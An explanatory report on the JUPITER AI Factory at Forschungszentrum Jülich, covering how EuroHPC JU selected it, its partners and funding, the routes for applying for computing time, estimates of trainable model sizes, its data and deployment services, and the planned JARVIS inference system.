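# The JUPITER AI Factory: Selection, Partners, Services and Place in Europe's Plan for Public AI Computing

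## What the JUPITER AI Factory is and how it was chosen

The JUPITER AI Factory (JAIF) is a publicly funded organisation in Germany that helps companies, researchers and public bodies develop artificial intelligence on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer. An exascale machine can perform at least one quintillion (10^18) calculations per second. JUPITER is at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in North Rhine-Westphalia. The centre's computing institute, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, coordinates JAIF. Users can apply for computing time and can also get advice, courses, data services and pre-trained models. JAIF is one of 19 AI Factories in Europe. The project began on 1 November 2025 and runs for three years.

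The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is the body behind the AI Factories. Through it, the EU and participating countries jointly fund supercomputers and grant access to them. It dates from 2018 and had deployed 12 supercomputers across Europe by July 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Researchers and companies could already apply for time on these machines before the idea of AI Factories emerged.

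An AI Factory combines a supercomputer with an organisation that helps people use it. A start-up, for example, may have good data and a promising idea for a model, but no staff who have ever divided a program among thousands of processors. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) defines an AI factory as having a supercomputer for AI (or an AI section of a larger one), an associated data centre, dedicated access and AI-oriented services. Under the regulation, an AI factory also attracts and pools people with the skills to use the machine, and it can be in one place or several.

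These centres support both training and inference. In training, developers run large amounts of data through a model to set its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A single training job for a large model can occupy thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, so its speed depends on the network between them as well as the chips. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Each request needs far fewer processors, but requests keep arriving and users expect quick replies. JUPITER's design suits training, and for inference JAIF is adding a cloud-based system called JARVIS, the JUPITER Advanced Research Vehicle for Inference Services.

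### The supercomputer

The Jülich Supercomputing Centre designed JUPITER with EuroHPC JU, which procured it, according to insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025). Of JUPITER's modules, the Booster matters most for AI. It has about 6,000 nodes (individual computers) with four NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips each, or about 24,000 chips in all, according to *JUPITER*, a slide presentation for a supercomputing conference by Lippert, Michielsen and colleagues (2025). Each chip combines a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic in AI. The Booster drew 17 megawatts while running the standard speed test for supercomputers.

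The other main computing module, the Cluster, is for work that needs general-purpose processors. It was planned to have 1,300 nodes, each with two Rhea1 processors from the European company SiPearl, but the chips were late and the Cluster was not ready when JUPITER opened. ITdaily's *European Jupiter Supercomputer Inaugurated with Exascale Performance* gave 2026 as the earliest date for it. The delay has little effect on AI training, which runs on the Booster. But it affects the case for JUPITER as a step towards European technological independence, because the Booster's main components, as ITdaily noted, are exclusively American.

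Descriptions of JUPITER give two very different speeds, both correct, because its speed depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. Scientific simulation usually needs 64-bit numbers, with which JUPITER performs one quintillion operations per second, or one exaflop. AI training can use much less precise numbers, and with 8-bit numbers JUPITER could exceed 40 exaflops. The TOP500 list, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, uses a 64-bit test, so a machine's rank is only a rough guide to how useful it is for AI.

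JUPITER entered the TOP500 list in fourth place in June 2025. It was still fourth in November 2025, when it reached the full exaflop, as OpenACC's *Europe's First Supercomputer Reaches 1 ExaFLOP/s* (2025) reported. In the November 2026 list, the Booster is fifth, behind LineShine, in Shenzhen, and three American machines, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine first topped the list in June 2026. JUPITER remains the most powerful supercomputer in Europe and the most energy-efficient in the exascale class, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*.

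Plans for the JUPITER supercomputer predate the idea of an AI Factory. Jülich applied to host the machine in February 2022 and was chosen that June. The parties signed the supply contract in October 2023, and technicians installed the system between January and May 2025. Selected research projects then got early access to adapt their programs to the new hardware while the operators were still tuning it. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz attended the inauguration on 5 September 2025. In November 2025, the JAIF partners expected full technical acceptance, the formal check that ends early access, in February 2026.

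### From the 2024 package to the calls

The AI Factories originated in a September 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, who announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. On 24 January 2024, the Commission introduced its "AI innovation package", a set of measures for AI start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). On the same day, it proposed changes to the law that governs EuroHPC JU in its *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024).

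The law had to change because running AI services for start-ups was not among the six objectives that regulation gave EuroHPC JU. The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments sit, added a seventh on 17 June 2024, and the amendment took effect on 9 July. EuroHPC JU could now buy supercomputers designed mainly for AI training, with the EU paying up to half of the purchase and operating costs. It could also appoint a "hosting entity", an institution that already houses a EuroHPC supercomputer, as an AI Factory, and Jülich's bid depended on this power.

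EuroHPC JU's governing board wrote the new task into its work programme in July, and on 10 September 2024 it opened two calls for applications:

- **EUROHPC-2024-CEI-AI-01** was for institutions that already hosted a EuroHPC supercomputer. A successful applicant would get a grant for AI Factory services and an amended hosting agreement, but no new main computer.
- **EUROHPC-2024-CEI-AI-02** was for applicants that wanted a new AI supercomputer or an AI upgrade to an existing one. Here EuroHPC JU would also buy the hardware and contribute to its running costs.

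Under either call, applicants could ask for an additional grant to build an experimental platform. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking amends its Work Programme* (2024) explained that the platform was for developing and testing European technologies that might later go into the main supercomputers.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls to Boost European Leadership* (2024) announced far more EU money for hardware than for services. Up to €800 million was available for new and upgraded machines, with a limit of €200 million for each. Services and experimental platforms together could receive up to €180 million, and each factory could receive at most €15 million from the EU for its services, over at most three years. National governments had to fund the rest.

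JAIF was selected under AI-01, the call for existing hosts, with the optional platform. EuroHPC JU did not name Jülich's call in its March 2025 announcement, but reports of that round make it clear. Connected Automated Driving's *New AI factories sites selected across the EU* states that two of the six winners came through the call for existing hosts and four through the call for new and upgraded machines. ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU selects 6 additional AI Factories* (2025) reports that Austria, Bulgaria, Poland and Slovenia were to install new systems, while France and Germany would attach their factories to exascale machines that EuroHPC JU had already commissioned.

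The criteria were mostly about people and plans. Under Article 9 of the amended regulation, the governing board had to consider:

- how close the supercomputer was to an established data centre, or how fast the connection to one;
- the applicant's plans for serving AI start-ups and researchers, and its ability to carry them out;
- the experience of the team that would run the services;
- its plans for working with other AI Factories and EU initiatives;
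- its contribution to training skilled people.

An existing host also had to show that its supercomputer had enough computing power to train large general-purpose models. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 58/2024* (2024) repeats this condition. Neither the regulation nor the decision specifies how much computing power is enough. The installation of JUPITER had only just begun when applications for the March 2025 round closed on 1 February, so Jülich must have relied largely on the machine's specification to show that it met this condition.

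### The decision of 12 March 2025

EuroHPC JU chose the 19 factories in three rounds.

| Announced | Countries | Main computers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Finland, Germany (Stuttgart), Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain (Barcelona), Sweden | New machines at five sites; an upgrade in Barcelona |
| March 2025 | Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany (Jülich), Poland (Poznań), Slovenia | New machines at four sites; exascale machines already on order or under installation in France and Germany |
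| October 2025 | Czechia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain (Galicia) | New machines at all six sites |

Germany, Poland and Spain each have two factories, so the 19 are spread over 16 countries.

Of the six AI Factories chosen on 12 March, Jülich's was the only one with an exascale machine close to completion and the only one for which EuroHPC JU announced an experimental platform, the future JARVIS. The French factory would also have an exascale computer, Alice Recoque, but it was still in development. JAIF's partners have emphasised the resulting lead. In June 2026, ISC High Performance's *The JUPITER AI Factory* (2026) still described JAIF as the only AI Factory with an exascale training system. A month later, EuroHPC JU was listing both Alice Recoque and JUPITER among the supercomputers it had deployed.

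Jülich's bid was also comparatively cheap. Akin Gump's *EuroHPC Announces Further Locations for AI Factories* (2025) put the combined EU and national investment in the six factories at about €485 million, an average of about €80 million each. JAIF's budget is lower, at about €55 million, probably because the public had already paid for its main computer.

### Who does what

Four institutions, one of them with two institutes taking part, make up the core of JAIF.

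The **Jülich Supercomputing Centre** leads the consortium and operates JUPITER. The centre's director, Thomas Lippert, is one of the project's leading figures, and Mathis Bode is JAIF's executive coordinator.

**RWTH Aachen University** takes part through its Center for Artificial Intelligence, led by the computer scientist Holger Hoos. The March 2025 announcements list the university as a main partner but don't assign it a sector. Its role is probably to contribute research on AI methods, which JAIF says it aims to combine with a supercomputer.

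The **Fraunhofer Society**, a large German organisation for applied research, contributes two institutes. The Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) works on developing and using large language models. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Europe's AI Booster* cites the institute's experience with the language model Teuken-7B and its ties to existing German AI programmes. The Institute for Applied Information Technology (FIT) has the broadest published list of tasks. Its staff help users train and optimise models, manage data, design user interfaces, develop the procedure for taking on new customers and write training courses. Fraunhofer FIT's *JUPITER AI Factory* lists energy, finance and insurance as the industries the institute deals with.

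**hessian.AI**, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence, pools AI researchers from the universities of the state of Hesse. It leads JAIF's work in education, culture and media, according to its announcement *55 million euro project for AI innovation in Europe*. It also brings experience with language models, start-up support and trustworthy AI. JAIF also covers health, climate, manufacturing and the public sector, but the partners' announcements are less clear about who leads in those areas.

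In addition to the core partners, EuroHPC JU lists several associated partners: the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which represents AI companies; the Lamarr Institute, which researches machine learning; and two German AI service centres, WestAI and hessian.AISC. These partners help JAIF reach firms and researchers who already use public AI support in Germany.

Since October 2025, JAIF has also had two AI Factory Antennas, one Belgian and one Hungarian. An Antenna is a national support centre that has no AI Factory machine of its own but gives users in its country remote access to a linked factory's supercomputer. Both are among the 13 Antennas that EuroHPC JU selected that month. HUN-REN SZTAKI, an institute of the Hungarian Research Network, leads the Hungarian one. The Antennas are funded separately from JAIF, although the EU's combined contribution to the 13 is, by coincidence,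 also about €55 million, with national governments matching it, according to AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025).

JAIF also works with other AI Factories. Its closest German counterpart is HammerHAI in Stuttgart, which EuroHPC JU chose in December 2024. JAIF plans to work with the French factory to develop federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without pooling their data.

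### The money and the dates

When EuroHPC JU selected JAIF, the partners announced about €55 million in total funding from EuroHPC JU, the German federal research ministry and the states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse. In *Consortium kick-off for the JUPITER AI Factory*, its account of the project's launch, hessian.AI divides the total into €25 million for the factory and €30 million for JARVIS, the new inference system. The €25 million pays for advice, courses, data work and other services.

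| Item | Cost | Funders |
|---|---|---|
| AI Factory services | €25 million | EuroHPC JU, German federal government, North Rhine-Westphalia, Hesse |
| JARVIS | €30 million | German federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia; also an EU grant |
| JUPITER (outside the €55 million) | about €500 million, with six years of operation | EuroHPC JU, German federal government, North Rhine-Westphalia |

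According to Fraunhofer FIT, EuroHPC JU provides half of JAIF's funding, the federal research ministry a quarter, and the states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse together the remaining quarter. For the €25 million for services, those shares would be €12.5 million from EuroHPC JU, €6.25 million from the federal government and €6.25 million from the two states. The European share would then fall within the €15 million that EuroHPC JU allowed per factory.

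Sources disagree on who funds JARVIS, the inference system. hessian.AI attributes the whole €30 million to the federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia, but CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes JARVIS as an EU-funded project. CORDIS has a separate entry under the same funding call for the factory, which it describes as a one-stop shop for start-ups, SMEs, industry, the public sector and science. The two entries fit the rules of the 2024 calls, which provided one grant for services and another for an experimental platform. Because CORDIS is the EU's own register, it is the better evidence on whether European money goes into JARVIS. The amount is still unclear. An even split between the EU and Germany would mean €15 million from each, but hessian.AI's account doesn't support that figure.

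The JUPITER supercomputer was bought with separate money. Half of its budget comes from EuroHPC JU and a quarter each from the federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia. These shares resemble JAIF's, but Hesse helps fund only JAIF.

The partners held their kick-off meeting near Aachen on 7 November 2025, six days after the official start. The grant runs until 31 October 2028, according to the project record in DKFZ's *JUPITER AI Factory* (2026). JARVIS was not yet available in June 2026, almost eight months into the grant, so users will have it for only part of the project's current term.

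## Getting computing time on JUPITER

JAIF helps people use JUPITER, but European users apply to EuroHPC JU for computing time. EuroHPC JU distributes the EU's share of the machine through calls that differ in who can apply, how much time they offer and how long a decision takes. Companies receive time in GPU hours, each of which is the use of one graphics processor for one hour.

Researchers have also been able to compete for computing time through a separate German competition. Helmholtz's *Gauss AI Compute Competition for JUPITER use starts* (2025) announced that about 15 million GPU hours were available, equal to use of the whole Booster for about 26 days.

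### Who is eligible and who pays

Applicants for time on JUPITER need to be based in an EU member state or in a country associated to Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's current funding programmes for research and for digital technology. *Access to EuroHPC Systems* sets this rule for supercomputers that EuroHPC JU acquired after 2020, which include JUPITER because its supply contract dates from October 2023.

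The longer country list in EuroHPC JU's FAQ, which includes the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Tunisia, applies to machines acquired before 2020. It is based on association to Horizon 2020, the previous research programme. A firm in one of those countries can use JUPITER only if its country has also joined one of the newer programmes. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) mentions all three programmes without distinguishing older machines from newer ones, so applicants outside the EU should follow the stricter rule.

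SMEs that work on AI, including start-ups, get free computing time for innovation projects. In EU usage, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. Larger companies pay for what they use, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, a guide from LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland.

EuroHPC JU doesn't appear to have published a price for JUPITER, so a larger company has to ask for one. Under the pricing principles that EuroHPC JU (2021) adopted, prices should be comparable to the market's but are also based on each machine's total cost of ownership, which leaves a wide range. JUPITER's budget of about €500 million covers six years of operation, so each GPU hour would cost about €0.40 if all of its roughly 24,000 chips ran without a break. Market prices are much higher. Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*,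 an entry in a commercial grants directory, values the smallest Large Scale grant, 50,000 GPU hours, at about $150,000, or $3 per hour. Because the 2021 principles also forbid prices that disrupt the market, a larger company would probably pay closer to the market price.

A larger company can avoid paying if it joins a research project funded by an EU programme and applies through the science route, or if it does open research, publishes the results and applies through the general calls for scientific computing.

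### The three routes for companies

Only companies can use the industrial routes, which are called Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale.

| | Playground | Fast Lane | Large Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | New users and small tests | Companies that already know supercomputers | Projects with high expected impact |
| Grant | 5,000 GPU hours | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU hours | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU hours |
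| Duration | 1, 2 or 3 months | 1, 2 or 3 months | 3, 6 or 12 months |
| Decision | Within 2 working days | Within 4 working days | Within 10 working days of a cut-off date |
| Assessment | Eligibility and technical check, in order of arrival | Technical check, in order of arrival | Technical check and expert review of innovation and impact |

The grant sizes come from the National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a Czech slide presentation from late 2025. *Get access*, from the Czech national supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, has the same limits but lists Playground grants as "up to" 5,000 GPU hours. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* confirms the upper limit of 50,000 GPU hours for Fast Lane but gives no minimum.

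The 2.4 million figure for Large Scale is less firm, because the maximum depends on the machine. The call's example is a request for 4,644,864 GPU hours on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, almost twice as much. Each machine also has a monthly limit, here 339,000 GPU hours. At that rate, the full request would take 13.7 months, but the call gives the figure as 12 months, which is also the longest grant it allows. An applicant should therefore check a large request against both the monthly limit and the total.

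Published cut-off dates for Large Scale also differ, mainly because older presentations are still in circulation. The 2026 call generally has two cut-off dates a month, but only one in January and none in August. A company that finished its proposal on 1 August 2026 had to wait until 15 September for the ten working days to start. The last two cut-offs in the call are 15 December 2026 and 4 January 2027, both at 10:00 Central European Time.

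### The route for science and EU projects

Universities, research institutes and public bodies apply through a separate call, as do companies that take part in EU-funded research projects. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) offers six-month grants that start within a month after a cut-off date. The call had six cut-off dates in 2026, the last on 11 December.

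Grants of computing time currently last six months. EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), a slide presentation from March, gives the duration as 12 months, but that figure is probably left over from an earlier call for "AI and data-intensive applications", whose grants lasted a year (EuroHPC JU, 2024).

These grants probably range from 20,000 to 90,000 node hours, as the Czech slides state. IT4Innovations gives the same numbers in GPU hours, but EuroHPC JU's call uses node hours. JUPITER has four GPUs per node, so 20,000 node hours there would be 80,000 GPU hours.

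Technical staff and outside experts review the proposals for excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. EuroHPC JU then awards time in the order the proposals arrived. Its 2025 access policy lets EU-funded research projects skip the evaluation and gives them priority, but the current call provides for peer review of all proposals, so EU-funded projects may still need a full scientific case.

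### Which calls include JUPITER

An applicant may be eligible for a call that doesn't offer JUPITER. In January 2026, *AI Factories Update*, a presentation for EuroHPC JU, still described JUPITER as "soon in production" (Axner, 2026). EuroHPC JU has since opened it in stages.

JUPITER's availability is clearest for Benchmark Access, which gives research groups and software developers a small amount of time to test how well a program runs. By October 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for Benchmark Access* (2025) listed JUPITER among the available machines. Development Access is for adapting and improving programs. In May 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for Development Access* (2025) included JUPITER but described the Booster as "currently unavailable".

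| Call | Grants across all machines | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 200 to 2,500 node hours for up to 3 months | Available in October 2026 |
| Development | 800 to 4,500 node hours for up to 12 months | Listed, but Booster closed in May 2026 |
| Regular | 20,000 to 1.8 million node hours for 12 months | 527,040 node hours in total |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000 to 3 million node hours for 12 months | Listed for 2026, without a figure for hours |
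| AI for Science and EU projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours for 6 months | Not named in the call text |
| Playground and Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU hours for up to 3 months | No machines named in the call text |
| Large Scale | From 50,000 GPU hours for up to 12 months | Named in Granted's summary, but not in the call text it reproduces |

Regular Access, for large research projects, is the only one of these calls with a published figure for JUPITER's hours. The Czech slides give a total of 527,040 node hours (about 2.1 million GPU hours), which is about 1% of what the Booster could deliver in a year. A single project could request between 25,000 and 220,000 node hours, so the largest grant would be 880,000 GPU hours. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for Regular Access Mode* (2025) covered only smaller machines, so JUPITER was probably added in the March 2026 round.

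Extreme Scale Access, which is for the largest research projects, includes JUPITER, according to LUMI's notice for the 2026 rounds. It has a separate track for industry. A decision can take up to six months, compared with up to four for Regular Access.

The evidence that JUPITER is available is weakest for the industrial routes, on which JAIF's start-ups depend. JUPITER is JAIF's machine and AI Factories exist to serve such firms, so EuroHPC JU presumably means to offer it through those routes. But a company that specifically needs JUPITER should check the list of systems in the call, or ask JAIF, before writing an application. EuroHPC JU can also close a machine to new projects at short notice when demand is high. During 2026, it stopped accepting new Large Scale projects on MareNostrum 5 and on LUMI's GPU section because of "exceptionally high demand".

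### Applying and being assessed

Applicants submit proposals through EuroHPC JU's online portal. EuroHPC JU is moving to a new platform but still accepts proposals on the old one, according to its *AI Factories Access Calls*.

A Playground application is a short template in which the company shows that its project fits the call and requests time on one machine. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) rules out competitive selection, so a project that passes the eligibility and technical checks gets time as long as hours remain. Fast Lane works in much the same way but is meant for applicants who have used a supercomputer before.

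Large Scale applicants must justify the amount of computing time, storage and support they request and show that they can use it. EuroHPC JU's peer-review office organises the evaluation, and a panel called the AI Factory Industrial Innovation Group makes the selection. The 2025 access policy exempts companies that have won challenge awards from the EIC Accelerator, an EU funding scheme for start-ups, from evaluation and gives them priority.

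It makes sense for a company new to supercomputers to start with Playground, measure how fast its program runs, and use the measurements in a proposal for more computing time. The tests should run on the machine the company wants to use later. For example, LUMI uses AMD GPUs and JUPITER uses NVIDIA GPUs, so results from one are a poor guide to speed on the other.

### What a grant can train

A grant of 50,000 GPU hours is enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for 90 days, which is about six of JUPITER's roughly 6,000 nodes. A grant of 2.4 million GPU hours is enough to run about 274 GPUs continuously for a year, or just over 1% of the Booster.

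To estimate what such a grant could train, we can reasonably assume that each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. JAIF's *JUPITER and its AI Factory* gives 80 exaflops for the whole machine with 8-bit numbers, or about 3.3 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip. Using 16-bit numbers halves that speed. The 80-exaflop figure probably also includes a doubling from a hardware shortcut that skips zeros, which ordinary training can't use. Halving again gives about 0.8 × 10^15, slightly below the assumed speed.

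Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40% utilisation, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. The two grants then provide:

- 50,000 × 1.44 × 10^18 = 7.2 × 10^22 operations
- 2,400,000 × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. About two of these are for predicting the next token, and the other four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore:

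computation = 6 × parameters × tokens

The same grant can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula then becomes 120 × parameters², which gives these results:

| Grant | GPUs kept busy | Model size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 GPU hours over 90 days | 2.3 | 7.7 billion parameters | 155 billion tokens |
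| 50,000 GPU hours over 90 days | 23 | 24 billion parameters | 490 billion tokens |
| 2.4 million GPU hours over a year | 274 | 170 billion parameters | 3.4 trillion tokens |

Developers often choose a smaller model and train it on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. With 50,000 GPU hours, a company could train a model with 8 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. With 2.4 million GPU hours, it could train one with 70 billion parameters on about 8 trillion tokens.

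All these figures assume that the entire grant goes into one successful run. Real projects also use some of their hours for trial runs, testing and restarts after hardware failures, so the final model will be smaller or trained on less text.

Many companies don't need to train a model from scratch. They can fine-tune an existing one, training it further on specialised data, which takes far less computation. Fine-tuning all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 290 GPU hours. Even a Playground grant would provide many times more than this, although fitting the model in memory would take several nodes.

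### Reporting back

Users agree to acknowledge EuroHPC JU's resources in related publications, contribute to events that publicise results and submit a final report when the grant ends. Even Playground users must submit this report, and Large Scale projects also submit a progress report.

### How applications go wrong

Some applicants choose a call they aren't eligible for. A university group can't use Fast Lane, however small its request, because the industrial calls are only for companies. A company can't apply to the science call unless it has an EU-funded project. Applicants also confuse the units. The industrial calls use GPU hours and the others use node hours, so mixing them up on JUPITER makes a request wrong by a factor of four.

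Other projects have software that doesn't scale, meaning that adding processors barely makes it faster. A program that works well on one GPU may spend most of its time exchanging data when it runs on 200. If utilisation falls from 40% to 10%, a grant of 2.4 million GPU hours provides only as much computation as 600,000 hours at 40%. Teams also have to rebuild any software compiled for Intel or AMD processors, because JUPITER's general-purpose processors are based on Arm designs. Applicants can get free help with both problems from EPICURE, a European support project that IT4Innovations recommends.

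These grants are poorly suited to a service that runs permanently. A start-up with a chatbot needs processors day and night, and more of them when many customers arrive at once. A grant ends after a year at most, and supercomputers normally run jobs from a queue. *The European Union's AI Factories*, a policy brief (Lemke and Schneider, 2025), concludes that the access routes can't match the on-demand scaling of commercial clouds. It considers prototyping and fine-tuning the best commercial uses. JAIF plans to use JARVIS, its separate inference system, to meet some of the demand for running models.

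Personal data can delay a project even after EuroHPC JU has approved it. According to CORDIS, JAIF promises compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but a company still needs its own legal basis to train a model on personal data such as patient records. It usually also needs a contract with the computing centre that processes the data for it. A Fast Lane grant lasts three months at most, so a company that starts on the paperwork after approval could lose much of its computing time.

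Companies may also be unprepared for the reporting duties. The grants provide computing time but no money, so the company has to pay the staff who write the reports. A start-up that wants to keep its methods secret should check before applying how much it will have to disclose.

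## Help with data, training and deployment, and the JARVIS inference system

A company needs more than computing time to turn a model into a product, so JAIF also plans to help with the work before and after training. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) lists 28 services in JAIF's catalogue, in six groups.

| Group | Services |
|---|---|
| Consulting | Finding uses for AI in a business; feasibility checks and roadmaps; guidance throughout product development |
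| Onboarding | Self-study material; interfaces for different skill levels; co-working with AI experts |
| Data | Finding datasets; labelling and preparing data; generating synthetic data |
| Model development | Data transfer and storage; virtual development spaces; prototypes; a catalogue of pre-trained models, with hosting for custom ones; fine-tuning; large-scale training; reinforcement learning; improving model performance; automated tuning of training settings |
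| HPC optimisation | First-level support; running and monitoring jobs; spreading work over many processors; reducing memory use; scaling up programs |
| Productisation | Shrinking models; benchmarking; deployment; monitoring; legal assessment |

Each entry is about a line long, with no price, waiting time or limit on how much help one firm can get.

### From first consultation to a running product

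For example, a 20-person firm that makes hospital software might want to adapt an open language model with 8 billion parameters to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes. The firm can contact JAIF by email or through EuroHPC JU's online form, which has an option for JAIF.

In a feasibility assessment, advisers would ask whether the firm has enough past letters, whether it is allowed to use them, and how many errors a doctor would accept. They should also establish the software's purpose, because its legal status depends on it. A program that only rewords a doctor's notes may fall outside the law on medical devices. If it also recommends a treatment, it is probably a medical device, and the firm faces a much longer approval process.

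The firm next has to prepare its data by matching each letter with the notes behind it, removing duplicates, and taking out names and other identifying details. JAIF offers to automate some of this on its own machines. For firms with too little data, it plans to find more through "data spaces", European schemes in which organisations share data under agreed rules. At the project's launch, Stefan Decker, director of Fraunhofer FIT, called his institute the link between these data spaces and JAIF's applications, according to *Consortium kick-off for the JUPITER AI Factory*.

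JAIF also offers synthetic data, which is data produced by a generative model or a simulation. The firm could use it to add examples of rare diseases that hardly appear in its letters. But a generator can repeat the same medical errors thousands of times, and one trained on real records can reproduce parts of them. The firm should therefore check synthetic records for copied passages and use only real cases for its final tests.

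The firm can then choose a model from JAIF's catalogue and fine-tune it. With 200,000 cases of about 2,500 tokens each, it would have 500 million tokens of training text. One pass takes 6 × 8 billion × 500 million = 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or about 17 GPU hours at the speed assumed earlier for JUPITER's chips. Even 50 trial runs with different settings, which JAIF's automated tuning service could organise, would take about 830 GPU hours, or about a sixth of a Playground grant.

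Memory is a bigger obstacle than speed. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. For 8 billion parameters, that makes 128 GB, but each of JUPITER's GPUs has only 96 GB of fast memory. Specialists can solve this in two ways:

- **Splitting the data.** Each of a node's four GPUs stores a quarter of the 128 GB, or 32 GB, and fetches the rest from the others when it needs it.
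- **Training fewer parameters.** In low-rank adaptation, the original model stays fixed and the firm trains small additions to it. A table of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters has about 16.8 million entries. Two narrow tables of 4,096 × 16 have about 131,000 between them, or 0.8% as many, and their product can adjust the whole table. The fixed model takes up 16 GB, so the job fits on one GPU.

Spreading a job over more GPUs makes it faster, but with diminishing returns. In the simplest method, each GPU has a copy of the model and works on different examples, then all the GPUs exchange and average their results. Suppose one training step takes 60 seconds on one GPU. On 60 GPUs, the calculation takes one second, but if the exchange takes another half-second, the step is only 40 times as fast and a third of the GPU hours are wasted. JAIF's advisers can help teams overlap the exchange with the calculation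 or reduce the amount of data exchanged. This help is most valuable to teams that train large models from scratch. The hospital firm hardly needs it, because its run would take about four hours on a single node.

The next step is benchmarking, and JAIF offers to compare a customer's model with competing applications. To test the model fairly, the firm should set aside all the cases from at least one hospital before training, because a model can do well on familiar hospitals just by learning their house style. Doctors would also have to check the drafts for invented or missing facts, since a wrong dose in a letter is worse than clumsy wording.

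The finished model may be too large for the customer's hardware, so JAIF also offers to shrink models. The firm's model takes up 16 GB when each of its numbers is stored in 16 bits. If the firm rounds the numbers to 4 bits, the model takes up about 4 GB and fits on an inexpensive graphics card in the hospital. Rounding can reduce accuracy, so the firm has to repeat its tests on the smaller model.

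JAIF describes its legal assessment as advice plus automated compliance checks. Two laws matter most for this firm. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent. The law still applies when names are replaced with codes if someone can link the records to patients. The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Its maker then needs, among other things, documented risk management, suitable training data and human oversight. JAIF can help prepare the paperwork, but it can't approve the product.

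Both laws are also changing. heise online's *JAIF* reports that on a 2025 visit to Jülich, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, confirmed plans to amend them. A legal check done at the start of a project may be out of date by the time the product is ready.

Finally, the firm has to install the model and watch how it performs. JAIF plans standard procedures for deploying models on different kinds of hardware, as well as tools to monitor models in use. Monitoring matters because a model that did well in testing can slowly get worse as hospitals change their forms, drugs and abbreviations.

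### Why a training machine makes a poor server

A supercomputer's job queue, or batch system, suits training. Users specify how many nodes a job needs and for how long, and scheduling software starts it when enough nodes are free. A training run can wait a few hours to start, and it can save its progress and resume after a fault. The queue also keeps an expensive machine busy.

A doctor who needs a letter can't wait in a queue. The firm could try to hold one node permanently, but most of the node's capacity would be wasted. If hospitals requested 2,000 letters a day and each took 10 seconds on one GPU, the work would need about 5.6 GPU hours a day. If the scheduler assigns whole nodes, as is usual on supercomputers, the firm would use up 96 GPU hours a day, 94% of them idle. The service would also stop whenever the job reached its time limit or the operators shut the machine down for maintenance.

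Cloud systems handle such work by running several services on the same hardware, starting more copies of a service when demand rises and moving services to another computer when one fails. Some AI Factories combine this approach with batch scheduling. According to EuroHPC JU, HammerHAI in Stuttgart will use the batch scheduler Slurm for large training jobs and Kubernetes, a standard program for managing cloud services, for changing workloads. Its machine was due to start operating in the second half of 2026, so it may offer a cloud-style environment well before JAIF does.

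### How JARVIS would work

Customers would reach JARVIS through standard cloud technologies. A program would send a request over the network and get an answer back, much as with a commercial AI service. JARVIS would also run some training. Fraunhofer IAIS lists refining trained models further among the system's tasks, and heise online mentions fine-tuning, so the hospital firm might eventually do all its work on JARVIS.

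The original design had many "islands", each with 4 to 16 tightly connected nodes with large memories, according to CORDIS's *Making AI faster and ready for the real world*. Unlike training, inference doesn't need a fast network across the whole machine, because requests are independent of each other. Each island only needs to be large enough for one copy of a model, and operators can serve more users by adding islands.

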